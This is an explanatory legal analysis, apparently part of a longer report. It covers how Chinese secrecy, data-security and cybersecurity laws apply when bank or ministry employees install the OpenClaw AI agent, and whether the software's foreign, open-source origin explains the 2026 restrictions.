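The Data Security Law's chapter on government data predates the sharing regulations and does not define the term. It applies to state authorities and to organisations that laws or regulations authorise to manage public affairs. State ownership alone does not make a bank's commercial records government data, but the chapter does cover data that a state bank handles to perform a public function under such an authorisation.

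### Personal information

Article 4 of the Personal Information Protection Law defines personal information as any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. This covers both a colleague's mobile number and a citizen's benefit application, whether or not anyone has classified the file.

Some personal information is sensitive because its leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The Network Data Security Regulation gives biometric data, religious belief, medical information, financial accounts and whereabouts as examples. Adding account numbers to a list of names can make the list more sensitive.

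Personal information and important data can overlap. Under the regulation, anyone who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, as the large state banks likely do, must follow two of the articles written for handlers of important data. The regulation does not classify the information itself as important data, although Fangda Partners wrote that data on at least 10 million people "appears" to count as important data.

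### How the law classifies networks and systems

Chinese law also classifies the systems that hold data, so an employee has to consider both what a document contains and which computer it is on.

**Classified systems** store or process state secrets. They are graded on the same three levels as the secrets, according to the most sensitive information they hold. Before anyone uses a system, a specialist body must test it and the local secrecy authority must approve it. The operator must then assess the risks at least once a year for a top-secret system and at least every two years for the others.

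Article 31 of the secrecy law prohibits connecting a classified system to the internet without the protective measures that secrecy standards require. It also prohibits storing or processing state secrets on unclassified systems. In practice, secrets are kept on a separate network. OpenClaw could not use an outside model there, because its requests would not be allowed to leave the network. A local model would avoid that problem, but an agent that can run commands would still change how the system works and would probably call for a new risk assessment.

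**Ordinary systems** come under graded protection, which translators also call ranked or multi-level protection. It is now Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law. It was Article 21 before the amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026, a date that Library of Congress' *China* (2026) confirms, and Eduverse's *China — Cybersecurity Law, as amended 2025* advises using the new numbers. The system has five ranks, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) explains by the damage a successful attack would do:

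| Rank | Harm to individuals and organisations | Harm to social order and the public interest | Harm to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | None | None |
| 2 | Severe or exceptionally severe | Some | None |
| 3 | – | Severe | Some |
| 4 | – | Exceptionally severe | Severe |
| 5 | – | – | Exceptionally severe |

Any one of the harms listed in a row is enough to give a system that rank. The rank applies to the system, so a sensitive spreadsheet moved to a low-ranked computer gets weaker protection even though it is just as sensitive as before.

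**Critical information infrastructure** receives additional protection under Article 33, formerly Article 31. The article lists finance, energy, transport, public services and e-government among the relevant fields and leaves the exact scope to the State Council, China's cabinet. A system qualifies if damage, failure or a data leak could seriously endanger national security or the public. A bank's payment system is an obvious candidate, but a stand-alone computer the bank uses to design posters is not.

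The computers on which staff could have installed OpenClaw themselves were mostly ordinary internet-connected machines. If everyone had followed the secrecy law, those machines would have held no state secrets, but they would still have held work secrets, personal information and commercial records. People do break the rule, as the researcher in Beijing Daily's later reminder did by uploading classified results to an AI application. Under leak-investigation rules in force since 2018, a state secret on an internet-connected device is treated as leaked if someone controls the device remotely.

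### An unclassified draft policy

A draft without a secrecy mark may still be a state secret. Suppose an official is drafting a change to fuel subsidies. If the ministry's list covers unpublished decisions of this kind, the draft should have been classified from the start, and the official may have failed to propose a secrecy level. If the draft summarizes a classified report, it should have a derived classification.

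When a draft meets the legal description of a state secret but is not on any list, the ministry must assign it a provisional level and report it to the secrecy administration within 10 working days. The administration then has another 10 working days to decide the draft's final status. The official must protect the draft in the meantime, which can be up to about four weeks.

Most drafts probably fall below this threshold. Many would still be work secrets, because an early leak could expose a disagreement between departments or let companies stockpile fuel. Once the ministry publishes the draft for consultation, that text no longer needs to be secret, but earlier versions with officials' comments may. An agent told to "find the latest version" could open all of them.

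### A bank's customer list

How Chinese law protects a bank's customer list depends on who the customers are. A list of individuals is personal information, and it is sensitive personal information if it includes account details. A list of companies may be neither personal information nor important data. Geopolitechs gives institutional customers' transaction flows as an example of general data, which China's rules on sending data abroad do not restrict. A list of companies can still be the bank's trade secret.

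Real lists usually mix different kinds of data. A list of companies usually names a contact person at each one, so it includes personal information. A list of defence suppliers with the dates and sizes of their payments could reveal military purchasing, and might be important data or even a state secret. Two files called "customers" can therefore need very different treatment, and an agent can't tell them apart without opening them.

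### A ministry's internal directory

The telephone numbers that public bodies publish need little protection. An internal directory usually also includes mobile numbers, room numbers and each person's responsibilities, all of which are personal information when they relate to named staff. The complete directory may also be a work secret if the ministry lists it as one, since an outsider could use it to impersonate a colleague or choose whom to target.

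For a department that does intelligence or weapons work, even the names and posts could be secret. Whether the document is secret depends on whose names it contains and what a reader could do with them, not on its format.

### Harmless files that reveal a secret together

The most difficult case is information scattered across several files. Suppose a ministry is planning an unannounced inspection of a chemical plant. A duty roster shows that three inspectors are away on Thursday, a travel folder contains their train tickets to a certain city, and an equipment form shows that they have borrowed gas detectors. Together, these files reveal the inspection's date, place and purpose, even though none of them mentions it.

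The inspection plan would probably be a work secret. Similar fragments about troop movements or the rescue of a failing bank could together form a state secret.

Article 36 of China's secrecy law requires secrecy authorities to guard against leaks that arise when data are combined or linked, and requires organisations to protect data that become state secrets as a result. The 2025 rules add a procedure for combinations that no list covers. If the data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the legal test for a state secret, the organisation must first protect them and then ask the central body responsible for that field to decide.

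The rules give no figure for precision or scale. A 2022 draft standard on important data used nearly the same phrase (PwC, 2022), so the difficulty extends beyond state secrets. Regulators would struggle to set one threshold for all data, because three files are enough in the inspection example, while traffic records might reveal nothing until millions have been collected.

A classification officer also cannot check every combination of files in advance, because a folder of 1,000 files contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Officials rely on context instead. They know which projects are sensitive, and they usually give each employee only part of the information.

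### What changes when an agent can read the whole computer

An agent with access to the whole computer weakens that protection, because people use such agents partly to search many files and combine their contents. If an employee asked OpenClaw to summarize the inspectors' week, it could open the roster, the tickets and the equipment form and write one paragraph describing the inspection. The employee would have made a request that seems routine, without choosing to disclose a secret.

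The summary is a new document, but no one has proposed a classification for it. Under the secrecy regulations, that step depends on a person who knows what the text says and where it came from. An employee who reads the summary can still propose a classification, but by then an outside model provider may already have received the three files.

The agent can also combine data over time. It may open the roster on Monday and the tickets on Wednesday, for unrelated tasks, and keep notes from both. Its memory files or the provider's records could then hold all the pieces, even though each request looked harmless at the time. The Network Data Security Regulation addresses part of this risk by barring companies that provide services to state bodies from linking those bodies' data without consent. That rule is of limited help when an employee uses a provider the state body doesn't know about.

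A folder for a single project may contain a published announcement, an internal draft, a contact list and an employee's own tax form. The law classifies these files by their contents, but the operating system grants access to the whole folder. Least privilege, which limits an agent to the access it needs, works well only if someone has already sorted the files by sensitivity. Otherwise, an agent that needs the announcement also gets the draft, the contacts and the tax form.

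A filter that looks for secrecy marks could find correctly marked state secrets, which should not be on an ordinary computer anyway, but it would miss unmarked work secrets, personal information and sensitive combinations of information. The regulation encourages organisations to label important data electronically, and an agency could extend such labels to its other files, but it would then have to label years of old documents and keep the labels correct as drafts changed. Telling staff not to install the agent, or allowing it only on a separate machine with a folder of public documents, takes much less time.

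## Which legal duties an unapproved agent puts at risk

China's main laws on secrecy, data and cybersecurity impose duties on the organisations that hold data, and one employee with an unapproved agent can put an organisation in breach of several of these duties. None of the laws mentions OpenClaw or forbids anyone to install it.

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a large state bank installs OpenClaw on an internet-connected office computer, links it to a work mailbox and uses a foreign model. The mailbox's attachments include a spreadsheet of customers with their account numbers and an internal report on lending between banks. When the employee asks the agent to draft replies to the week's unanswered messages, it opens both attachments and sends their text to a model provider abroad, without anyone else at the bank knowing.

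Most of the duties fall on the bank. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, binds "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide network services. Regulators can also fine "directly responsible" staff, which could mean the employee, a manager or both.

### If the files include a state secret

The secrecy law's limits on connected devices apply here only if the files include a state secret. If the lending report is one, whoever kept it on an unclassified computer had already broken Article 31 of the Law on Guarding State Secrets. The agent then causes a breach of Article 29 by sending the report over the internet without the protection that secrecy rules require. Both are breaches even if no outsider reads the report.

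Installing OpenClaw on a classified computer would be worse, because connecting to an outside model would also break the law's ban on unprotected internet connections. Staff may not remove or alter a classified system's security programs without authorization, and an employee might have to do so to get OpenClaw running.

Article 57 punishes these breaches with disciplinary action based on their seriousness and sets no fine. If the usual disciplinary rules do not cover the employee, the secrecy authority presses the employer to deal with the case. After a major leak, Article 58 extends discipline to the managers directly responsible. Prosecutors can prosecute a breach that amounts to a crime. The law's implementing regulations, which China's State Council (2024) revised, make the head of an organisation responsible for its overall secrecy work and each employee directly responsible for secrecy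 in their own post.

The legal risk is lower for work secrets, because the secrecy law has no penalty specific to leaking one. The last clause of Article 57 covers other breaches of the law and may apply to a careless employee.

### The bank's duties over its data

Article 27 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021) requires anyone who handles data to have a security management system for the entire workflow, train staff and take technical protective measures. NPC Observer lists the 2021 text as current.

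A single unauthorised installation does not prove that the bank broke Article 27, because the article requires necessary measures, not perfect results. A regulator would probably ask whether the bank controlled what staff could install, warned them about agents and acted once it knew. Article 29 requires a bank to remedy a risk immediately after discovering it, and to notify users and report to the authorities after an incident. A bank that cannot tell which emails the agent opened will struggle to decide whom to notify.

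The customer spreadsheet raises a more specific problem under Article 12 of the Network Data Security Regulation. An organisation that passes personal information or important data to another must agree the purpose, method, scope and security duties with the recipient, by contract or similar means. It must also supervise the recipient and keep a record of the processing for at least three years. The bank has no agreement with the model provider and no record. The terms the employee accepted when opening an account are a poor substitute for an agreement, since the bank is not a party to them.

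The bank could argue that it never provided the data, because the employee acted without authority. That argument may help it under Article 12, but it raises the question of whether the bank complied with Article 9, which makes it primarily responsible for the security of its data and requires measures such as access control.

If the lending report counts as important data, Article 31 of the regulation also requires the bank to assess the risks before handing it over. The bank has to examine whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how honest and law-abiding the recipient is, and whether the contract can effectively bind the recipient. The employee's agent sent the report without this assessment. Handlers of important data must also report to the authorities every year on their risks, including any data they have sent abroad. If the bank did not know about the agent, its annual report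 would be wrong.

A large state bank is likely to hold data on more than 10 million people, so it must in any case appoint a data security officer from its management and set up a body to run training, risk monitoring and drills. That officer would have good reason to want a written rule about agents.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect ten weeks before the notices became public. According to the Library of Congress, the amendment was the first change to the law since 2017.

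The amendment added Article 20, on AI, but OpenClaw's users cannot violate it because it places no duties on them. In CSET's translation, the article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, and promoting the use of AI. The chapter on penalties sets none under this article. An official could cite it to support either closer supervision of agents or wider use of them.

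The older security duties, now in Articles 23 and 27, are more relevant. Network operators must have internal security rules and operating procedures, guard against viruses and intrusions, back up and encrypt important data, and deal promptly with vulnerabilities. Running an outdated copy of OpenClaw with a known flaw puts compliance with the vulnerability duty at risk.

Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months. OpenClaw's logs are temporary, but this may not breach the rule, because the law requires records of the network's operation and of security incidents, and the bank's own equipment may produce those. Those records would show that the computer had contacted a model provider, but probably not what it had sent.

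The amendment mainly affected fines. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, Fang Yu writes that the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million in April 2026), and that lawmakers added large data leaks as a ground for punishment.

The employee's spreadsheet would probably not lead to a fine of that size. Article 61 gives large-scale data leakage as an example of "severe" consequences, which carry a fine of RMB 500,000 to 2 million. Higher fines, up to RMB 10 million, are for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. An agent that brought down a payment system would fit that description much better than one that sent a customer list abroad.

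### Critical infrastructure and security review

If the bank operates critical information infrastructure, it must also vet staff in key posts, train employees regularly, and test its network security at least once a year. It must sign a security and confidentiality agreement with each supplier of network products or services (Article 38). Nobody sells OpenClaw, so the bank would have no obvious supplier to sign with except a model provider and perhaps a cloud company.

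Article 37 requires a national security review when such an operator procures a network product or service that may affect national security. One employee's download probably doesn't count as procurement by the bank, and a free program on an office computer probably doesn't reach the national security threshold. That could change if the agent had access to a core banking system.

The penalty is also hard to apply to free software. Under Article 67, an operator that uses an unreviewed product pays a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. OpenClaw is free, so any fine on the bank would have to be based on the cost of the model or other paid services. The regulator could still order the bank to stop using the program and fine the responsible staff RMB 10,000 to 100,000 each.

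These rules matter more to a bank that wants to adopt OpenClaw officially. Its managers would have to decide whether a review was necessary and find someone to take on the supplier's duties. That may be one reason some institutions required approval first, although no source has mentioned it.

### Sending the data abroad

Using a foreign model triggers the data-export rules, which vary by type of data and organisation. Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store in China the personal information and important data from their operations there. If they truly need to send any of it abroad, they must normally pass a government security assessment first. Because this duty depends on the data, it can apply to an ordinary office computer as well as to the payment system.

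Article 37 of the Network Data Security Regulation requires the same kind of assessment before other organisations send important data out of the country. An organisation is exempt if it has properly identified and declared its data and the authorities have not told it, directly or through a published list, that the data are important. The bank can rely on this exception only if it identified its data first.

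Personal information can leave China under any of eight conditions in Article 35. The bank can pass the government assessment, obtain certification or use the official standard contract, all of which take preparation. Another condition covers transfers necessary for a contract with the customer, such as a payment to a foreign account. Summarising a spreadsheet for an employee's convenience is hard to describe as necessary for such a contract. The last condition allows for exemptions in other rules, so some small transfers can be lawful.

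An employee who reaches the model through a relay may not know which country the text goes to. The bank would have to find out to know which of these rules applied.

Article 46 of the Data Security Law sets the penalties for unlawfully exporting important data. DigiChina's translation gives only one range of fines for organisations, RMB 100,000 to 1 million, but the Chinese text also has a higher range for serious cases, up to RMB 10 million. For personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law allows larger fines in serious cases, up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

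### The central bank's data rules

The People's Bank of China's data-security measures are the rules that most closely fit the spreadsheet. Since 30 June 2025, they have applied to electronic data in the areas the bank supervises, including payments, credit reporting, the interbank market and anti-money-laundering work. State secrets remain under the secrecy law.

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2025) explain in *Key Implications of PBoC Data Measures and Actions* that the measures single out "highly sensitive" items, including client information that may contain trade secrets and sensitive personal information such as bank account details. A document takes the level of the most sensitive item that someone could extract from it, so one account number can make a long letter highly sensitive.

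In principle, banks may not store highly sensitive items on staff computers or export them from their systems. They also may not send such items through internet information services, except to individual customers who ask for their own data. The employee's spreadsheet may already have broken the storage rule. OpenClaw then saved another copy of the contents in its transcript and sent them to an internet service, which is very close to what the measures prohibit.

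If the employee had shared the file with an approved contractor, the bank would have had to investigate the contractor first and include certain terms in the agreement. Systems that store important data need at least level 3 graded protection, and those that store core data need level 4. An office computer with a folder of OpenClaw transcripts is unlikely to meet either standard.

After an incident, a bank must act immediately, inform clients and report to the central bank. Zheng and colleagues cited an older rule with a 12-hour limit for the report. Clifford Chance's *The People's Bank of China Data and Cyber Security Measures* (2025) notes that separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 August 2025.

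The main penalties in the central bank's measures come from the Data Security Law, according to Data Thinking Notes' condensed English version, *Understanding the PBOC's New Data Security Management Measures*. A bank may receive a lighter penalty if it can prove that it took the required precautions and responded immediately.

Commercial banks must also follow the National Financial Regulatory Administration's data rules. These require a security assessment before a bank shares data or entrusts it to someone else, according to a summary by the regulator that the insurer ZhongAn has posted online.

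### Penalties in the bank case

Where a cell gives more than one range, the higher ranges apply when the violation has serious consequences or, under some articles, when the violator refuses to correct the problem. The fines cannot simply be added together, because China's law on administrative penalties bars regulators from fining the same act twice.

| Breach | Fine for the bank | Consequence for responsible staff |
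|---|---|---|
| Sending a state secret over the internet (secrecy law, Articles 57, 58 and 62) | None in this law | Discipline, or prosecution for a crime |
| Weak data protection or failure to report an incident (Data Security Law, Article 45) | RMB 50,000–500,000; RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 10,000–100,000; RMB 50,000–200,000 |
| Breaking the rules for core data and endangering national interests (same article) | RMB 2–10 million | Prosecution for a crime |
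| Passing on personal information without an agreement or supervision (Network Data Security Regulation, Article 55) | Up to RMB 1 million in serious cases or after a refusal to correct | RMB 10,000–100,000 |
| Sharing important data without a risk assessment (same regulation, Article 57) | RMB 50,000–500,000; RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 10,000–100,000; RMB 50,000–200,000 |
| Weak network security (Cybersecurity Law, Article 61) | RMB 10,000–50,000; RMB 50,000–500,000; RMB 500,000–2 million; RMB 2–10 million | Up to RMB 1 million |
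| Weak security as an operator of critical infrastructure (same article) | RMB 50,000–100,000; RMB 100,000–1 million; then the same two top ranges | Up to RMB 1 million |
| Sending important data abroad unlawfully (Data Security Law, Article 46) | RMB 100,000–1 million; RMB 1–10 million | RMB 10,000–100,000; RMB 100,000–1 million |

Most of these fines are small for one of the world's largest banks. A fine of RMB 100,000 or a disciplinary record would matter much more to the branch managers and heads of IT who decide what staff may install. Several of the provisions also let regulators suspend a business or revoke a licence, though an incident involving a single spreadsheet is unlikely to lead to either.

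### The same installation in a ministry

If the employee is instead a ministry official whose mailbox contains a draft policy and a file of benefit applications, the secrecy law still applies, but the banking rules and most of the fines do not. Under Article 72 of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 49 of the Data Security Law and Article 60 of the Network Data Security Regulation, a state body that neglects its duties faces correction orders or discipline for the officials responsible.

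Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires state bodies to keep personal information and commercial secrets confidential and not to share either unlawfully. Under Article 40, they must follow a strict approval procedure before they entrust a contractor with storing or processing government data, and they must supervise the contractor's work. Article 15 of the regulation also requires them to define what the contractor may do with the data.

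If the ministry says it never entrusted the benefit file to a model provider, then the official disclosed it without permission, which is a problem under Article 38. If the ministry did entrust the file, it did so without the required approval.

A contractor may not keep or use government data without the state body's consent. A foreign provider that stores requests for 30 days under its standard terms would be keeping a ministry's files without that consent, probably unknowingly. The same rules could also apply to a state bank when it performs a public function.

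#### The 2024 rules on online government applications

In May 2024, the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the office that controls the structure and staffing of public bodies issued rules on the security of online government applications. The rules cover official websites, mobile apps and mini-programs that offer public services, official social media accounts, and internet email systems, according to *解读《互联网政务应用安全管理规定》* (2024) by ZoTrus, a Shenzhen company that hoped to win encryption business from the rules.

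The list covers an official's mailbox if it runs on the ministry's internet email system, so the ministry has to protect the mailbox under these rules whichever program reads it. A private agent on the official's computer is not itself on the list. The rules would apply much more directly to a district that offered citizens an OpenClaw assistant through an official app.

The legal basis of the rules, listed in their first article, consists of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a set of Party measures that make Party committees responsible for cybersecurity. A ministry's leaders may therefore have to answer to the Party as well as to a regulator.

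#### The October 2025 guidelines on language models

In October 2025, five months before the notices, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, published the closest thing to a rulebook for officials who want to use AI. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026) is a translation of that text.

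For common tasks such as drafting documents and answering questions, departments should use only models that their developers have filed with the cyberspace authorities. The law firm Reed Smith writes that in practice only local companies and foreign companies with a presence in China can apply for the filing. A foreign model that an official reaches through a relay is therefore very unlikely to qualify.

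The guidelines also call for central deployment, with provinces and central bodies running the models and supplying them to lower offices. County governments should not normally build their own. Departments should test a system before launch, control who has access, keep and audit logs, and defend against prompt injection. An official who installs OpenClaw on their own bypasses all of these steps.

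The guidelines require departments to keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models and to guard against leaks from combining sensitive data. Departments should install technical "guardrails" so that secrecy does not depend only on each official's judgement. The guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents, so only the private installation and the choice of model would put the official's OpenClaw in conflict with them.

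The guidelines are a self-described "basic reference" and contain no penalties. Ignoring them is not automatically an offence, but an official who did so would struggle to argue that the installation was reasonable.

### With a Chinese or a locally run model

Replacing the foreign model with a Chinese or local one changes only some of the duties at risk. The table applies if the Chinese provider's servers are in China and the bank or ministry runs the local model on its own machines with its own staff.

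| Duty | Foreign model | Chinese cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep state secrets off unclassified machines | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Meet the conditions for sending data abroad | Applies | Falls away | Falls away |
| Agree terms with the recipient of personal information or important data | Applies | Applies | Falls away |
| Assess the risks before sharing important data | Applies | Applies | Falls away |
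| Keep a bank's highly sensitive items off internet services | Applies | Applies | Falls away |
| Keep a bank's highly sensitive items off staff computers | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Get approval before an outsider processes government data | Applies | Applies | Falls away |
| Secure the network, fix flaws and respond to incidents | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Using the Chinese model avoids the export problem and, if its developer has filed it, meets one of the recommendations in the October 2025 guidelines. But the bank has still given customer data to an outside company without an agreement, and the ministry has still skipped its approval procedure. Under domestic data law, a provider in Hangzhou is an outside party, just like one in California, until the organisation has made the proper arrangements.

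If the model runs locally, the duties about recipients do not apply to it. They still apply if the agent sends the text out another way, such as through a foreign chat app or a translation skill. The approval requirement would also apply if a contractor maintained the ministry's machines.

The October guidelines allow language models on classified systems only in line with the national secrecy authority's requirements. Running the model locally does not in itself permit an organization to process state secrets with it.

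### Did these laws produce the notices?

The laws support restrictions like those in the notices. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires internal security rules, and Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires data-security management. The secrecy law requires organisations that handle secrets to monitor their systems and deal promptly with risks. A rule about which software staff may install is an ordinary way to carry out these duties.

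The published evidence doesn't show whether the authorities issued the notices under these laws. Bloomberg Law's report gives "security reasons" but no statute, and Reuters' sources did not name one either. Among the public advisories, the NVDB's guide mentions compliance risks but cites no law. The industrial security centre came closest to citing one when it referred factories to MIIT-related rules on protecting industrial control systems and grading the security of the industrial internet. Those rules have little to do with a ministry's email, and the centre's warning does not cite the Data Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law or the secrecy law.

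Several kinds of authority could lie behind a notice:

- **An employer's own authority.** A bank or ministry can decide what runs on its computers and networks without invoking a particular article. This would explain why the rules differed so much between institutions.
- **A regulator's supervision.** Under Article 44 of the Data Security Law, regulators that find relatively major risks can summon an organisation and require it to remove them. Reuters' source who said that regulators had instructed state firms may have been describing something of this kind, or a less formal request.
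- **Emergency powers over cyber risks.** Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law lets provincial and higher authorities require organisations and staff to collect and report information when the risk of incidents rises. The reported order to declare existing installations resembles this, but the article does not mention banning a program.
- **An order from the secrecy authority.** Article 52 of the secrecy law requires it to order equipment out of use if an inspection reveals a risk of leaking state secrets. This fits a particular computer better than a general instruction to staff.

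The employer's authority is the simplest explanation for most of the reported rules, including a ban on phones that use the office network, but it does not explain the reported extension to military families. The Cybersecurity Law and the secrecy law both leave detailed rules for the armed forces to their commanding body, the Central Military Commission, so any basis for the extension is probably in military rules.

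A leaked or published notice could settle much of the question of which laws the restrictions rest on. Chinese regulations often name the laws behind them in the opening article, as the 2024 rules on government applications do, and a formal notice might do the same. An internal message to staff might equally cite no laws.

### Why notices were useful anyway

Sending a state secret to a foreign model was illegal long before March 2026, and the bank's customer data already had strong protection on paper. Readers may fairly ask what a new instruction could add.

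The main advantage of an instruction not to install the agent is that it applies before the agent has opened any files. The laws apply when somebody mishandles a particular kind of data, and by then the text may already be on a provider's server. Checking for the program is also easier than proving a breach of the secrecy law, which requires finding out what the agent sent and whether the content was secret.

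An instruction not to install the agent also spares employees a legal judgement they are badly placed to make. Without it, the bank employee in the example would have to know whether the lending report was important data, whether an account number made a letter highly sensitive, and where the model's servers were.

Some of the harm that worried officials falls outside the most serious offences. If an agent deletes a folder of public reports, the employer loses the reports but nothing leaks, and the deletion may breach only a general duty to protect data.

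Managers also had their own reason to issue a dated instruction, since it would help show that the bank had tried to prevent a leak if an employee later caused one. The Network Data Security Regulation allows lighter penalties for organisations that limit the damage themselves or promptly correct a minor breach. Ordering employees to declare installations gives an organisation the chance to do so. Higher fines had been in force since January, which made this protection more valuable, although nothing in the reporting shows that managers had the fines in mind.

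A bank that sends round a notice banning the agent but never checks its computers has a weak defence if the regulator asks how it enforced the ban. A total ban also stops harmless uses that an approval rule could allow, such as summarising published statistics on a separate machine. It may also push keen employees to use the agent at home with work files.

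## Whether foreign and open-source origin mattered

OpenClaw's creator is Austrian, and by March 2026 he worked for OpenAI, an American company. Beijing and Washington restrict each other's technology so often that OpenClaw's origin could seem enough to explain the notices. None of the Chinese advisories on OpenClaw makes this argument, but it is easy to construct:

1. A foreign developer could put harmful code into OpenClaw, or a foreign government could compel the developer to do it.
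2. Users in China would not notice the code.
3. Data from their computers could then reach a foreign state.

If all three claims hold, a ministry has reason to avoid OpenClaw even when an expert has configured it.

### Could a foreign developer plant harmful code?

Anyone who controls a program's releases can add code to them, and American authorities have legal power over OpenAI and its staff. Nobody has reported that Steinberger added harmful code or that a government asked him to. The argument depends only on the possibility of this, which exists for almost any foreign program in a Chinese office.

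The MIT licence lets a Chinese ministry keep its own copy of OpenClaw and never install another release from Steinberger, an option users would not have with most commercial software. Steinberger, or a government pressing him, has power only over people who keep installing his updates.

However, an agency that replaced the official version with its own copy would need programmers to bring over each security fix. Without them, it would avoid a hypothetical foreign backdoor but be left with known flaws that any criminal could exploit.

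### Would users notice?

Anyone can read open-source code, but that doesn't ensure that somebody has. OpenClaw released new versions so often that a reviewer who approved one might be running different code a few days later. Researchers did examine OpenClaw closely, but it had hundreds of ordinary mistakes, and a developer who wanted to hide a backdoor would try to make it look like one of them.

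OpenClaw also depends on third-party packages that the installer downloads with it. Reading its own code reveals little about what those packages do. After installation, skills add more outside code or plain-language instructions.

The file that users install can also differ from the public code. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years gaining trust in the XZ Utils project, which makes a compression tool common on Linux systems, put a backdoor into its releases. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. Openness helped him work out what had happened, but only after the releases were public.

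A state body can close much of this gap by reviewing one version, building the program from that code and blocking automatic changes. An employee who installs OpenClaw on their own will do none of this. The claim that users would not notice is therefore fairly strong for the installations the notices addressed, but weaker for a version an institution had checked.

### Would data reach a foreign state?

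Data is more likely to leave China through ordinary use of OpenClaw than through hidden code. When a user gives OpenClaw a memo, the text goes to the model provider, not to OpenClaw's developers, so the user's choice of model matters more than the program's origin. If the provider is American, a US court or agency might be able to demand the memo from it.

Malicious code could still try to send files directly, although a block on unapproved connections would make this harder.

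Foreign origin is thus a good reason to keep official documents away from foreign models, but a weaker reason to ban OpenClaw itself. An employer worried mainly about foreign providers could have exempted staff who used a Chinese model. Bloomberg's and Reuters' sources mentioned no such exemption, but the full wording of the notices is unknown, and employers may have left one out because a simple rule is easier to enforce.

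### Reasons to think that origin counted

A Bloomberg report republished by ThePrint connects the notices with Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security". This doctrine, which Xi introduced in 2014, extends national security beyond armies and borders to fields such as the economy, culture and technology, and covers both domestic and foreign threats. Bloomberg also notes that Beijing has warned of foreign actors targeting geospatial and genetic information. Precise maps can help a foreign military, and genetic records can reveal permanent facts about a whole population.

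These warnings show that Chinese officials take foreign data collection seriously. However, they concern particular datasets, and most office computers do not hold maps of that kind or genetic records. The doctrine is also too broad to single out foreign software. Bloomberg cites the Communist Party's earlier campaign against Chinese internet companies as an example of official unease about losing control of new technology. Alibaba had collected so much data and become so central to daily life that officials regarded it as a threat. That precedent suggests that a popular agent could worry the Party whether it was Chinese or foreign.

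Stronger evidence comes from eight weeks before the notices became public. Reuters reported on 14 January that Chinese authorities had recently told domestic companies to stop using cybersecurity software from roughly a dozen American and Israeli firms (*Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, 2026). Two people briefed on the matter said officials feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the instruction.

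Bloomberg then saw a government directive requiring organisations to identify any products from the listed companies and replace them with domestic technology by the end of June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*). The directive gave no evidence for its claim that the companies had ties to intelligence agencies. In a related notice dated 19 December 2025, a securities regulator described Palo Alto Networks as having a "US-Western intelligence background".

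Four of the sixteen companies Lee names said they did not sell products in China. Their presence on the list suggests that the authorities chose at least some of the companies by origin and line of business, without checking which products Chinese firms used.

The Times of Israel's *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, a longer version of the Reuters story, cites analysts who say that security software has sweeping access to company networks and individual devices, which could in theory support spying or sabotage. AI agents such as OpenClaw can have similar access. The analysts are also suspicious because security companies often employ intelligence veterans and work closely with their countries' defence establishments. Nobody has reported such links for OpenClaw.

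The January directive suggests that officials may already have distrusted foreign programs with deep access when they read about OpenClaw in March. But in January the authorities reportedly named companies, set a deadline and demanded Chinese replacements, while no source has described a March notice that told staff to switch to a Chinese agent.

### Reasons to doubt it

The NVDB's guide of 11 March is hard to reconcile with fear of the developer. The NVDB recommended the official version over third-party copies, told users to follow OpenClaw's own security announcements and, for financial trading, told them to use official components. This advice makes users more dependent on the foreign project. If the ministry had suspected Steinberger's releases, it would have made more sense to recommend a copy that Chinese engineers had checked.

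The NVDB wrote for the general public, and a state bank may need stricter rules than a student. Officials may also have suspicions they prefer not to publish. But the other advisories on OpenClaw also emphasize permissions, settings, plug-ins and errors. Bloomberg itself observed that government warnings had "focused mostly on the technology".

The danger the NVDB saw in third-party copies also does not depend on nationality, since a copy hosted in Shanghai could contain malware as easily as one hosted in California.

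### Did the notices cover Chinese versions?

If the notices also banned Chinese products built on OpenClaw, foreign origin can't have been the whole reason for the restrictions. The best clue to whether they did is the phrase "related apps" in Bloomberg's account of what staff had to report. The same article uses "OpenClaw apps" for products from Tencent, JD.com and other Chinese companies, so the reporters may have understood "related apps" to include them. But the notices themselves could have used a narrower term.

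Investors seem to have expected some effect on Chinese companies. After the news, Tencent's shares lost much of that day's gain, and shares in MiniMax, which had launched MaxClaw in late February, fell more than 1%. These moves show only what traders feared, since they had not seen the notices either.

Related apps would have been difficult to list. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), by the vulnerability research institute of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 (360漏洞研究院), distinguishes projects that build on OpenClaw's code from those whose teams borrowed the design and wrote their own. An agent written entirely in China could still need access to the same files, commands and accounts. A rule based on what agents can do would cover such an agent, but a rule limited to programs containing Steinberger's code would not.

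An exemption for Chinese products would not prove that nationality was decisive. A state firm can sign a contract with Tencent, and a regulator can summon Tencent's managers, but these controls have no obvious equivalent for a free program that an employee downloads from GitHub.

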